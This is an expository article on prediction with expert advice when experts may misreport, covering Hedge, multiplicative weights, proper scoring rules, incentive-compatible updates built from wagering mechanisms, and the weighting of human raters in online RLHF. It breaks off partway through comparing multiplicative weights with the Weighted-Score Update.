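# No-regret learning and incentive compatibility when expert advice is strategic

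## Prediction with expert advice, honest scoring and human preference data

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm (the learner) makes a decision each round and sees its result before making the next. In every round, several experts give the learner forecasts, which it has to combine without knowing in advance whose are good. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) traces the problem back to Hannan and Cover. A simple and nearly optimal solution has existed since the 1990s, in which the learner gives each expert a weight and cuts the weights of those who turn out wrong.

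The classical theory treats experts as sources of numbers. But an expert who is a person or a firm may care about how much weight the learner gives them, because weight can bring influence, reputation or income. They may then report a forecast they don't believe. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) models this formally, and *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) changes the assumption about what the experts want. In both papers, the goal is a learner that predicts nearly as well as its best expert while giving no expert a reason to lie. The same question has since arisen in training language models, where human raters judge a model's outputs and the developer has to decide how much weight to give each rater.

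### One round, and how to score the learner

The learner faces K experts over T rounds. Each round concerns one event that will either happen or not, such as rain tomorrow or a candidate's victory, and runs in this order:

1. Each expert i forms a private belief bᵢ, the probability between 0 and 1 that they assign to the event.
2. Each expert sends the learner a report pᵢ, also between 0 and 1, which may or may not equal bᵢ.
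3. The learner makes its own prediction p̄. It either picks one expert at random, expert i with probability πᵢ, and repeats that expert's report, or it takes the average of all reports, weighted by the πᵢ.
4. The outcome y becomes known: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not.
5. A loss function ℓ turns predictions into penalties between 0 and 1. The learner incurs ℓ(p̄, y) and expert i incurs ℓ(pᵢ, y).

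The share of weight held by expert i is πᵢ. The learner keeps a raw weight wᵢ for each expert and divides it by the sum of all raw weights, so the shares add up to 1. The classical model includes experts' reports but not their beliefs (step 1), which Roughgarden and Schrijvers added.

Nothing in the protocol restricts the outcomes. They may follow a pattern, or an adversary who knows the algorithm may choose them to do as much damage as possible. No learner can guarantee a low total loss under those conditions (if every expert forecasts badly, so will the learner), and so the theory uses a relative measure. Regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the single expert who did best in hindsight:

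R = E[Σₜ ℓ(p̄ₜ, yₜ)] − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(pᵢₜ, yₜ)

A learner is no-regret if its regret R grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. For example, a regret of 2√T is 200 after 10,000 rounds, an average of 0.02 per round. After a million rounds, the average is 0.002.

### Hedge and multiplicative weights

Two update rules dominate the subject. Both start every expert at wᵢ = 1 and shrink the raw weights after each outcome. Hedge uses an exponential factor, and the multiplicative weights update a linear one:

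Hedge: wᵢ ← wᵢ · exp(−η · ℓᵢ)

Multiplicative weights: wᵢ ← wᵢ · (1 − η · ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is expert i's loss in the round, and the step size η sets how strongly one round's loss changes the weights. For small η the two rules are almost the same, since exp(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small.

This example uses three experts, a quadratic loss (p − y)² and a step size of 0.5, which is much larger than anyone would use over a long run but makes the changes in the weights easy to see. The event happens in the first round but not in the second.

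| Expert | Round 1: report, loss (y = 1) | Share after round 1: Hedge, multiplicative weights | Round 2: report, loss (y = 0) | Share after round 2: Hedge, multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.01 | 0.376, 0.383 | 0.8, 0.64 | 0.324, 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.16 | 0.349, 0.355 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.365, 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.64 | 0.275, 0.262 | 0.3, 0.09 | 0.311, 0.305 |

A learner that starts with equal shares and follows one expert at random has an expected loss of 0.27 in the first round. Under Hedge, its expected loss in the second round is 0.353, because it now favours expert 1, whose second prediction is badly wrong. Its total expected loss is 0.623. Expert 2 has the lowest total loss, 0.41, despite not being the most accurate in either round, so the learner's regret after two rounds is 0.213 (0.218 under multiplicative weights).

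Two rounds are too few for the method to show its worth. The long-run guarantee comes from a short argument that Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, give in full. Let W be the sum of all raw weights, which starts at K. Under multiplicative weights, a round in which the learner's expected loss is L multiplies W by exactly 1 − ηL, which is at most exp(−ηL). After T rounds, therefore, W is at most K · exp(−η · total learner loss). On the other hand, W can never be smaller than the raw weight of one expert, and an expert with total loss Lᵢ still has a raw weight of at least (1 − η) to the power Lᵢ. Put the two together, take logarithms, and for η up to ½ the result is

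total learner loss ≤ (1 + η) · Lᵢ + (ln K)/η

for every expert i, the best one included. Since Lᵢ cannot exceed T, the regret is at most ηT + (ln K)/η. A large step size makes the first term large and a small one the second; η = √(ln K / T) balances them and gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln K).

Hedge has a guarantee of the same order. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a regret bound of √(2T ln K), with η = √(2 ln K / T). For three experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 148, or 0.015 a round. The step size is also about 0.015, so the worst possible forecast reduces an expert's raw weight by only 1.5 per cent. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts, reaching only about 400 with 3,000 of them.

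*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(T ln K) for losses in general. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) credits Orabona and Pál with a lower bound of this order that holds for finite T. For the quadratic loss, however, Freeman and colleagues point out that a well-tuned Hedge that averages the reports has regret of order ln K, which does not grow with T.

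Finding exactly optimal play is harder than finding the optimal growth rate of regret, and mathematicians are still working on it. One natural kind of adversary ranks the experts by their record so far and fixes a set of ranks. In each round it tosses a coin to decide whether to advance the experts at those ranks or all the others. Some strategy of this kind is asymptotically optimal for the adversary with up to five experts, but Calder and Drenska proved that none is with six or more.

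### Losses that an honest report minimises

The choice of loss matters much more once experts choose their reports. Suppose an expert believes that the event has probability b and wants to minimize expected loss. A loss is proper if, for every b, reporting p = b minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does. Forecasters call a proper loss a proper scoring rule.

The quadratic loss is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. By the expert's own belief the loss will be (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b, so the expected loss is

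b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2bp + b = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The expert cannot change the term b(1 − b), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero when p = b and positive everywhere else. An expert who believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.21 from an honest report, 0.25 from a report of 0.9 and 0.30 from a report of 1.

Some reasonable-looking losses do not behave like this. Under the absolute loss |p − y|, the expected loss is b + p(1 − 2b), which is linear in p, so reporting either 0 or 1 is always optimal. As Roughgarden and Schrijvers illustrate, an expert who believes 0.49 will report 0, and the learner receives a confident "no" from an expert who is nearly undecided.

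### Why an expert might misreport

A proper loss makes honest reporting optimal for an expert who wants to minimize expected loss. If the expert wants weight instead, whether a proper loss is still enough depends on whether they want raw weight or a share of the total weight.

Pollsters are the standard example of experts who care how much weight their predictions get. Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe how the website FiveThirtyEight, at the time of their paper, combined polls into an election forecast, gave more weight to pollsters with a better record, and published its ratings of them. A pollster with a low rating could lose business. Freeman and colleagues add the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that gave its top 2 per cent of forecasters the title "Superforecasters" and perks such as paid conference travel. The incentive is clear in both cases, but it is an inference that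 any pollster or forecaster misreported because of it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers take their evidence of actual misreporting from weather forecasting.

Consumer weather services have a habit of overstating low chances of rain, known as the "wet bias". *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) measured it by comparing about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places in the United States with the rain that fell. When The Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time.

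The usual explanation for why forecasters overstate the chance of rain is that people blame them after getting wet on a day that was supposed to be dry, but don't much mind carrying an umbrella for nothing. Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* credits this explanation to the statistician Nate Silver, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers also attribute the bias to the public's dislike of surprise rain. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead present the bias as a bid for more influence on a combined forecast, which the weather data do not support.

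The bias may not even have been deliberate. Bickel and Kim suspect that software caused it. The Weather Channel's forecasters did not enter a probability; they changed a verbal forecast, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the numbers to fit, apparently treating all probabilities below 30 per cent as much the same. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined some 4.5 million of the channel's forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and found that the average probability was slightly below the observed frequency of rain, though a dry bias elsewhere could have offset a wet bias at low probabilities. The wet bias is good evidence that a published probability can differ from the best available one, but poor evidence that experts lie to gain weight.

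### Belief regret and incentive compatibility

If experts misreport their beliefs, the regret guarantees for Hedge and multiplicative weights still hold but may become worthless, because regret compares the learner with the best expert as judged by the reports. Suppose that all K experts believe the event has probability 0.9 but report 0.5, and that the event happens every round. Under the quadratic loss, the learner loses 0.25 a round, as does each expert's report, so the regret is zero. Predicting with any expert's true belief would have lost only 0.01 a round.

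Belief regret captures what went wrong. It puts beliefs in place of reports in the second term:

belief regret = E[Σₜ ℓ(p̄ₜ, yₜ)] − minᵢ Σₜ ℓ(bᵢₜ, yₜ)

In the example, this regret is 0.24 a round, so it grows in proportion to T and reaches 2,400 after 10,000 rounds. It can also fall below ordinary regret, because an expert may happen to exaggerate in the right direction. Freeman and colleagues call it strategic regret, while Roughgarden and Schrijvers speak of the experts' "true" losses. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) considers a learner who invites one weather forecaster from a pool each day, and observes that no learner can expect small regret in this sense unless something ties reports to beliefs.

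Incentive compatibility supplies the tie. In the version of Freeman and colleagues, an algorithm is incentive-compatible if in every round, for every belief bᵢ and every possible report p,

E[next share πᵢ, if i reports bᵢ] ≥ E[next share πᵢ, if i reports p]

where the expert works out both expectations with bᵢ as the probability that y = 1. The inequality must hold after any history and whatever the other experts report. That is a strong demand, and a useful one, because an expert who faces such an algorithm need not study its workings or guess what the others will say. When everyone accordingly reports their belief, regret and belief regret are the same number, and any bound on the first is a bound on the second.

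The definition covers only a myopic expert, one who looks only to the next round. It also considers one expert at a time, so it does not rule out a group agreeing to misreport together, which Roughgarden and Schrijvers treat separately. Finally, it requires an honest report to be a best choice, but not the only one. A learner that always gives every expert equal weight therefore satisfies the definition trivially, since no report changes the weights, but it never learns who is accurate and its regret can grow in proportion to T. No regret and incentive compatibility are each easy to achieve alone, but it is hard to make the weights respond to accuracy without making some lie profitable.

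### Preference data and online RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. As Hao and Duan describe it, the developer first fine-tunes the model on worked examples of a task, which yields a reference model. The model then produces two responses to the same prompt, and human raters say which they prefer. Good worked examples are hard to get in large numbers, and comparing two responses is easier for a rater than writing a good one.

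There are two common ways to improve a model using comparisons. The older one first trains a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The developer fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring response a to response a′ is σ(r(a) − r(a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A response that scores two points higher than another is then preferred about 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from the reference model.

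Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Hao and Duan use, leaves out the separate reward model. Write M(a|x) for the probability that the model in training gives response a to prompt x, and M₀(a|x) for the same probability under the reference model. If raters preferred a to a′, DPO adjusts M to reduce

−ln σ( β · ln[M(a|x)/M₀(a|x)] − β · ln[M(a′|x)/M₀(a′|x)] )

The expression falls as the model M raises the probability of the preferred response a relative to that of the rejected response a′, compared with the reference model M₀. The parameter β sets how strongly departures from the reference model count. At the start of training, M equals M₀, so the expression is ln 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a and halves that of a′, the expression drops to about 0.626 when β = 0.1.

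In online RLHF, the newly trained model generates the next batch of responses, raters compare them, and training resumes. Some systems repeat this cycle every week. This repetition makes the theory of expert advice look relevant. With a single batch of data, a rater can't build up a record or influence later rounds. Over many rounds, a developer could track each rater's accuracy and give more weight to the accurate ones, although according to Hao and Duan current practice simply averages the raters' answers. Schemes for reweighting raters exist, including Hao and Duan's, and they rest on the following correspondence.

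| Expert advice | Online RLHF |
|---|---|
| Expert | Rater |
| Event | "Response a is better than response a′" |
| Belief b | The probability the rater privately gives to that statement |
| Report p | The probability or choice the rater submits |
| Outcome y | The preference that users' later experience verifies |
| Share of weight π | The rater's fraction of the combined preference |

Hao and Duan adopt this correspondence as a modelling assumption, but for actual preference data it is a hypothesis, and each row can fail. A forecaster predicts an event, whereas a rater who prefers the shorter of two summaries may only be expressing a taste. Many rating tools accept only a choice between two responses, not a probability. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but verifying a preference requires somebody to establish later which response was better, and the people who do so are using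 a model that the raters' own reports helped to shape. The raters' motive also needs checking, because Hao and Duan assume that raters want weight in order to pull the model towards their own preferences, whereas a pollster wants a good rating.

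## Raw weight or share of weight: what the expert is assumed to want

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert wants to maximize its raw weight after the current round, while Freeman and colleagues assume that each wants to maximize its share of the total weight. Experts are myopic in both models. The choice of objective matters because multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss, a standard algorithm, is truthful for experts who want raw weight but not for experts who want a share.

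### Raw weight and proper scoring rules

Roughgarden and Schrijvers study algorithms that multiply an expert's raw weight by a positive number f(p, y) after each round. This multiplier depends only on the expert's own report p and the outcome y. An expert with belief b and current raw weight w therefore expects a next raw weight of

w · [b · f(p, 1) + (1 − b) · f(p, 0)]

The current raw weight w is fixed and nobody else's report appears in the formula, so the expert picks the p that makes the bracket largest. If f is a proper scoring rule (here a reward, so higher is better), p = b does this for every belief. Otherwise, there is some belief for which another report makes the bracket larger, and an expert who holds that belief gains by lying. The update is therefore truthful exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule, and honesty is the only best report exactly when the rule is strictly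 proper.

Multiplicative weights passes this test with any proper loss. Its multiplier is 1 − ηℓ, so the expected multiplier is 1 minus η times the expected loss, and an honest report maximizes it by minimizing the expected loss. With the quadratic loss and a step size of 0.5, an expert who believes 0.7 expects a multiplier of 0.895 from an honest report and 0.875 from a report of 0.9.

Other scoring rules also work. Adding a constant to a proper rule, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves it proper, so a designer can rescale any bounded proper rule to make it always positive. This doesn't work for the logarithmic score, which gives the expert the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, because that score has no lower limit. The design problem is therefore easy in this model when the loss is proper, and Roughgarden and Schrijvers spend most of their paper on the absolute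 loss, which is not proper.

### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge is not truthful even for experts who want raw weight, as Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, note. Its multiplier is exp(−ηℓ), and under the quadratic loss the bracket becomes

b · exp(−η(1 − p)²) + (1 − b) · exp(−ηp²)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero and rearranging gives the best report:

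ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[b/(1 − b)] + η(2p − 1)

Without the last term, the solution would be p = b. The last term pushes the report away from ½, so the expert overstates the event's probability when b is above ½ and understates it when b is below ½. With a step size of 0.5, an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 does best to report about 0.75, which raises the expected multiplier from 0.9040 to 0.9049.

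The expert exaggerates because exp(−ηℓ) is convex in the loss, so a variable loss gives more expected weight than a steady one with the same average. An honest report of 0.7 leads to a loss of 0.09 or 0.49. A report of 0.75 leads to a loss of 0.0625 or 0.5625. This wider spread raises the expert's expected weight, even though the expected loss also rises slightly, from 0.21 to 0.2125. The exaggeration gets smaller as the step size does. At η = 0.015, about the right value for three experts and 10,000 rounds, the same expert would report 0.701.

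### Groups that collude

When experts want to maximize raw weight, honest reporting also remains optimal under one kind of collusion, in which a group coordinates its reports and the members who gain can compensate those who lose (transferable utility). Roughgarden and Schrijvers measure the group's success by the sum of its members' expected raw weights, each calculated from that member's own belief. Each term depends only on that member's report, so the sum is largest when every member is honest. Any proper scoring rule therefore protects against misreporting by groups as well as individuals. They note that this is rare, since results for auctions, for instance, tend not to hold once bidders collude.

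The protection depends on how the members compensate each other, as an example from *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) helps to show. Three experts put the chance of rain at 40, 50 and 90 per cent. Under the quadratic loss, their honest reports lose a total of 0.62 if it rains and 1.22 if it doesn't. If all three report 60 per cent instead, they lose 0.48 or 1.08, which is 0.14 less in either case. Under multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.5 and starting weights of 1, the group is certain to end up with 0.07 more raw weight than honest reports would give it.

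Yet the sum that Roughgarden and Schrijvers use falls by 0.07, because each member expects, by their own belief, to lose raw weight by reporting 60 per cent. Both calculations are right. Suppose raw weight earns money at a fixed rate. If the members can only agree on fixed side payments in advance, at least one will expect to be worse off, and the deal fails. If the side payments can depend on whether it rains, the group can give every member what an honest report would have earned and then divide the surplus. The theorem covers only fixed payments.

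Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that a sure gain of this kind exists under every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, provided the members disagree. Under the quadratic loss, the group reports its average belief and lowers its total loss by the sum of the squared distances from that average, here 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. For other rules, let G(b) be the expected score of an honest expert with belief b. Strict properness makes G strictly convex. If the members have equal stakes, they all report the value q at which the slope of G equals the average of its slopes at their beliefs. Whatever the outcome, the gain per member is the average height of G(q) above the tangents to G at those beliefs. This gain is positive because a strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, and members who disagree cannot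 all have belief q.

Neyman and Roughgarden observe that collusion of this kind would also deprive the learner of information, because identical reports hide the experts' disagreement and make it impossible to track who is accurate. They constructed a truthful payment rule that rules out sure gains, but it makes each expert's reward depend on the other experts' reports. The multiplier f(p, y) can't do this because it depends only on the expert's own report p and the outcome y.

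### How the total spoils honesty

An expert who wants a larger share of the weight must also consider the total weight, which depends on the outcome. Freeman and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which multiplicative weights uses the quadratic loss, expert 1 believes the probability is 0.5, and all the other experts report 0. Suppose there are three experts, each with a starting weight of 1, and the step size is 0.5.

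If the event happens, experts 2 and 3 each have a loss of 1 and their raw weights halve, so together they hold 1. If it doesn't happen, they lose nothing and together hold 2. Expert 1's raw weight becomes 1 − ½(1 − p)² or 1 − ½p². Dividing by the totals and averaging over the two outcomes gives an expected share of

½ · [1 − ½(1 − p)²] / [2 − ½(1 − p)²] + ½ · [1 − ½p²] / [3 − ½p²]

The table compares honesty with the best report, which is about 0.533.

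| Expert 1's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share | Expected raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.875/1.875 = 0.4667 | 0.875/2.875 = 0.3043 | 0.3855 | 0.8750 |
| 0.533 | 0.891/1.891 = 0.4712 | 0.858/2.858 = 0.3002 | 0.3857 | 0.8745 |

The lie lowers expert 1's expected raw weight, as the theorem about proper scoring rules requires, but it raises the expected share.

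To see why, consider how much share a little extra raw weight brings. If expert 1 has raw weight w and the others together have A, the share is w/(w + A), and it rises at a rate of A/(w + A)² as w increases. At the honest report this rate is 0.284 if the event happens and 0.242 if it doesn't. Raw weight is worth more to expert 1 in the case where the others have just lost half of theirs. It therefore pays to be a little more accurate in that case at the cost of being less accurate in the other, which means reporting more than 0.5. Write v₁ and v₀ for the two rates. The best report satisfies

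p/(1 − p) = b · v₁ / [(1 − b) · v₀]

Both rates change with p. At p = 0.533 they are about 0.280 and 0.245, and the two sides balance. If v₁ and v₀ were equal, the solution would be p = b and honest reporting would be optimal.

The profitable lie isn't always in the same direction. With only one rival, who again reports 0, expert 1 does best to report about 0.486. The rate A/(w + A)² is highest when the expert and the rivals hold equal weight, and here the rival's loss makes their weights less equal. To choose a profitable lie, an expert therefore needs some idea of what the others will report.

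The gain in the three-expert example is only about 0.0002, and gains from this kind of lie are generally small when the step size is small. At η = 0.015 the best report is 0.501. But the example shows that multiplicative weights is not exactly truthful for experts who want a larger share of the weight, even with a strictly proper loss. To fix this, Freeman and colleagues propose updating the shares directly, with a rule that is linear in each expert's own loss and keeps the total at 1.

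### The problem in 1989

Statisticians had studied experts who want relative weight long before either model. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (1989), Bayarri and DeGroot consider a decision maker who gives each expert a prior weight and updates it once the outcome is known. They ask what an expert should report to maximise the updated weight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that this work predates the research on low-regret learning and gives no guarantee of how well the decision maker will predict over time.

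According to *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008), what an expert should report depends heavily on how much weight the expert already has. An expert whose prior weight is close to zero should put all the probability on a single outcome, while one whose prior weight is close to one should never do this.

The same contrast appears under Bayes' rule, where the decision maker multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to what happened, then divides by the total. Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability 0.4, while all the others report 0.2. If the expert has 1 per cent of the weight, it expects a share of 0.0124 after an honest report and 0.0192 after declaring the event certain. It has little to lose, and if the event happens, the others will have forecast badly. If the expert has 99 per cent of the weight, a report of 1 would lose all of it if the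 event did not happen, and the best report is about 0.29, between the expert's own belief and the others' forecast.

As Valsecchi reports it, Bayarri and DeGroot also found that the only differentiable utility function under which honesty is always best is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's updated weight and everyone else's combined weight. Under Bayes' rule, this utility equals the logarithmic score of the expert's report, which is strictly proper, plus terms that the report cannot affect. But an expert with this utility would value going from 1 to 2 per cent of the weight about as much as going from 50 to 67, which is unusual and differs from the preferences of someone paid in proportion to their share.

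### Which number do experts want?

Freeman and colleagues argue that reputation is relative, because doubling every expert's raw weight would leave the learner's predictions unchanged and give no expert more influence. In their example, after an honest report, expert 1's raw weight falls from 1 to 0.875 whatever the outcome, but the expert's expected share of the weight rises from 0.333 to 0.386. An expert who looked only at raw weight would think the round had gone badly. Under multiplicative weights, no expert's raw weight ever rises, however accurate the expert is.

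Experts may also care about their share of the weight because it affects their pay. Mortazavi and colleagues describe an agency that selects one forecaster for each event and pays that forecaster a fixed fee, say $1,000. If the agency selects each forecaster with probability equal to their share, a forecaster with a share of 0.2 expects $200 from the next event. Because the total fee is fixed, one forecaster can expect more only if others expect less.

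Forecasting competitions have the same feature in a stronger form. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest over one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice correctly forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1, and the best score wins. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she reported 0 or 1 instead, she would win half the time. The paper also cites a real case, the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the website Kaggle, who admitted to skewing the predictions. This is better evidence of strategic misreporting than the wet bias in weather forecasts, but the contest had a single winner, which creates a much stronger incentive to gamble than multiplicative weights does.

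Raw weight is the right assumption when an expert's reward doesn't depend on how the others do. Suppose the learner pays every expert $100 per unit of raw weight after each round. A rival's bad forecast then changes nobody else's payment, and multiplicative weights with a proper loss makes honesty optimal. The learner's bill, though, varies with the total raw weight. The payment also has to be proportional to raw weight, since a bonus for passing some threshold could again make gambling worthwhile.

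Later theory has mostly followed Freeman and colleagues. In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) assume that each expert wants to be selected by the learner, and they call the raw-weight setting "slightly, yet importantly" different. Share of weight is clearly the better model for experts who seek influence over a combined forecast, because influence is a fraction of a whole. The choice is less clear for pollsters, since a published rating may bring them business regardless of their share of the aggregate.

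Whether human raters care about raw weight or share of weight depends partly on how the developer pays them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) assumes that workers want long-term influence or payment. A developer could pay raters by raw weight, but a rater who also wanted to influence the model would still have reason to care about their share.

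## Weighted-score updates: treating influence as money to be wagered

The experts' shares of the weight always add up to 1, so one expert can gain share only if others lose it. Bettors competing for a common pot are in the same position. Freeman and colleagues used this similarity to turn a betting scheme into a learning algorithm that is truthful for myopic experts and has regret of order √(T ln K).

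### Dividing a pot by accuracy

A wagering mechanism is a one-off bet among several people. Each person i stakes an amount mᵢ and makes a report about an uncertain event. The stakes go into a common pot, and a fixed formula divides the pot once everyone knows the outcome. In parimutuel betting on horses, for example, those who picked the winner split the pot in proportion to their stakes. But these bets reveal little about what the bettors believe, because a bet on a horse does not state a probability, and whether it is worth making depends on how much others have bet on the same horse.

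Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, looked for a formula that would get an honest probability from every member of a group. With a sponsor this is easy, since the sponsor can pay each person by a proper scoring rule. Without one, the inaccurate forecasters have to pay the accurate ones. Kilgour and Gerchak had already found a way to do this when everybody stakes the same amount, and Lambert and colleagues extended it to unequal stakes. If ℓ is a proper loss between 0 and 1, person i gets back

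mᵢ · (1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the average loss of the whole group, weighted by stake. A person whose loss equals the average gets exactly their stake back. Anyone more accurate makes a profit, and anyone less accurate loses money.

In *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms*, Brown and Shi illustrate the formula with three people who stake $30, $20 and $10 on a game. The table gives their payouts under the quadratic loss.

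| Stake | Report | Loss and payout if the event happens | Loss and payout if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.70 | 0.09, $33.26 | 0.49, $25.76 |
| $20 | 0.50 | 0.25, $18.98 | 0.25, $21.98 |
| $10 | 0.35 | 0.4225, $7.76 | 0.1225, $12.26 |

The payouts add up to $60 in both cases. This property, budget balance, holds for any reports, because each person's profit is mᵢ(ℓ̄ − ℓᵢ) and deviations from a weighted average sum to zero under the same weights. Since ℓᵢ and ℓ̄ both lie between 0 and 1, no payout can be negative, and no one can lose or gain more than their stake.

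The formula is also truthful. Person i's loss appears in it twice, once directly and once as part of the average ℓ̄, where its weight is i's fraction of the pot. With S for the total pot, collecting the two gives a payout of

mᵢ − mᵢ(1 − mᵢ/S) · ℓᵢ + (an amount that i's report cannot change)

Expert i expects the middle term to be smallest when i reports its true belief. The last term depends on the other experts' losses, and therefore on the outcome, but it is added separately, so it gives i no reason to misreport.

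For the quadratic loss, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) describes the same payouts as bets between pairs of people. In each pair, the less accurate person pays the other the difference between their losses, multiplied by mᵢmⱼ/S. In the example above, if the event happens, the person who staked $30 collects $1.60 from the one who staked $20 and $1.66 from the one who staked $10.

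In their 2008 paper, Lambert and colleagues proved that every truthful and budget-balanced mechanism with smooth payouts must use this formula if it meets three further conditions. Payouts must not depend on people's names. A change of report that raises one person's expected payout must not raise anyone else's. And people must not be able to gain by splitting a stake between several accounts, a condition the paper calls sybilproofness. The only remaining choice is the proper scoring rule, which may vary with the size of the pot.

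One drawback is that nobody can win more than 100 per cent of their stake, while a racecourse bet on an outsider can pay many times that. Lambert and colleagues considered removing the cap by dividing the pot in proportion to stake times score. This version is not truthful. It is also equivalent to multiplicative weights, since if the stakes are shares of weight and the score is 1 − ηℓ, the payouts are exactly the shares that multiplicative weights produces.

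They suggested that it would be approximately truthful in a large group, where one person has little effect on the total, but the total can still depend on the outcome. Suppose an expert who believes 0.5 faces a very large number of rivals who all report 0, with a step size of 0.5. If the event happens, the total weight halves, so each unit of the expert's raw weight gives twice the share it would otherwise. The best report is then 2/3, further from the expert's belief than the 0.533 that was best against two such rivals.

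### From stakes to shares

Freeman and colleagues turn a betting mechanism into a learning algorithm by treating each expert's share πᵢ as the expert's money. In every round, the experts stake their current shares, and the payouts become their shares for the next round. Budget balance keeps the sum of the shares at 1, and non-negative payouts keep each share from going below zero. If the betting mechanism is truthful, so is the algorithm, because any misreport that raised an expert's expected share in the next round would also raise the expert's expected payout from the bet.

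Mortazavi and colleagues point out that the converse also holds. If a learner's update is truthful and sets the next shares using only the current shares, the reports and the outcome, then it is a truthful wagering mechanism with budget balance and no negative payouts. Choosing a truthful algorithm of this kind therefore means choosing one of these wagering mechanisms.

Unlike ordinary bettors, experts don't decide how much to stake, which removes one complication. Lambert and colleagues (2014) found that if people would change their beliefs on learning what others know, their reports can be slightly biased, because the total amount staked is then a clue to the outcome. In the learning problem, the total is always 1, so it carries no information about the outcome.

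Sybilproofness protects the learner less than it protects a betting pool. An adviser gains nothing by splitting an existing share between two accounts, but if every new account starts with a share of 1/K, an adviser who registers under ten names starts with ten times the influence of one who registers once. The learner has to prevent that by other means.

### Why experts cannot stake everything

If experts stake their whole share every round, the algorithm is truthful but can have very high regret. Suppose two experts start with equal shares, and expert 1 always reports 1 while expert 2 always reports 0. When expert 1 is wrong and expert 2 is right, expert 1's share goes from π₁ to π₁(1 − 1 + π₁), which is π₁ squared. Three such rounds in a row reduce a share of ½ to ¼, then 1/16, then 1/256. Recovery is much slower because no share can more than double in a round.

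Suppose that expert 1 is wrong in the first 10 rounds and right in the next 1,000. After the tenth round, expert 1's share is 2 to the power −1,024. A thousand doublings still leave it negligible, so the learner keeps following expert 2, who is wrong every time. The learner's total loss is about 1,001, expert 1's is 10, and the regret is about 991 in 1,010 rounds. With 20 wrong rounds at the start instead of 10, recovery would take more than a million rounds.

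Freeman and colleagues' remedy is to let each expert stake only a fraction η of its share, with η at most ½. An expert then loses at most that fraction of its share in one bad round, so its share gets close to zero only after a long run of poor forecasts. With η = 0.026, which is about right for two experts and 1,010 rounds, expert 1 in the example still has a share of about 0.43 after the ten bad rounds, and the final regret is about 27.

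### The Weighted-Score Update

An expert's next share is the part kept back plus the payout on the part staked:

next πᵢ = (1 − η) · πᵢ + η · πᵢ(1 − ℓᵢ + ℓ̄)

Here ℓ̄ is the average loss weighted by share, which is also the expected loss of a learner who follows one expert at random. Collecting terms gives the Weighted-Score Update, or WSU:

next πᵢ = πᵢ · [1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)]

An expert's share rises when its loss is lower than the learner's and falls when its loss is higher. The shares can be updated directly, without keeping separate raw weights or dividing by a total.

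WSU is truthful because an expert's report p does not affect the part of its share that it keeps back, and a truthful mechanism governs the part it stakes. More generally, as *Incentive-compatible Bandits* notes, an update is truthful under a proper loss if each expert's next share is a decreasing linear function of that expert's own loss. If the loss is strictly proper, the honest report is the only best one for an expert whose share is strictly between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers only myopic experts, since an expert who plans several rounds ahead can sometimes gain a very small amount by misreporting.

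Multiplicative weights looks almost the same when written in terms of shares:

next πᵢ = πᵢ · [1 − η′(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)], where η′ = η/(1 − ηℓ̄)

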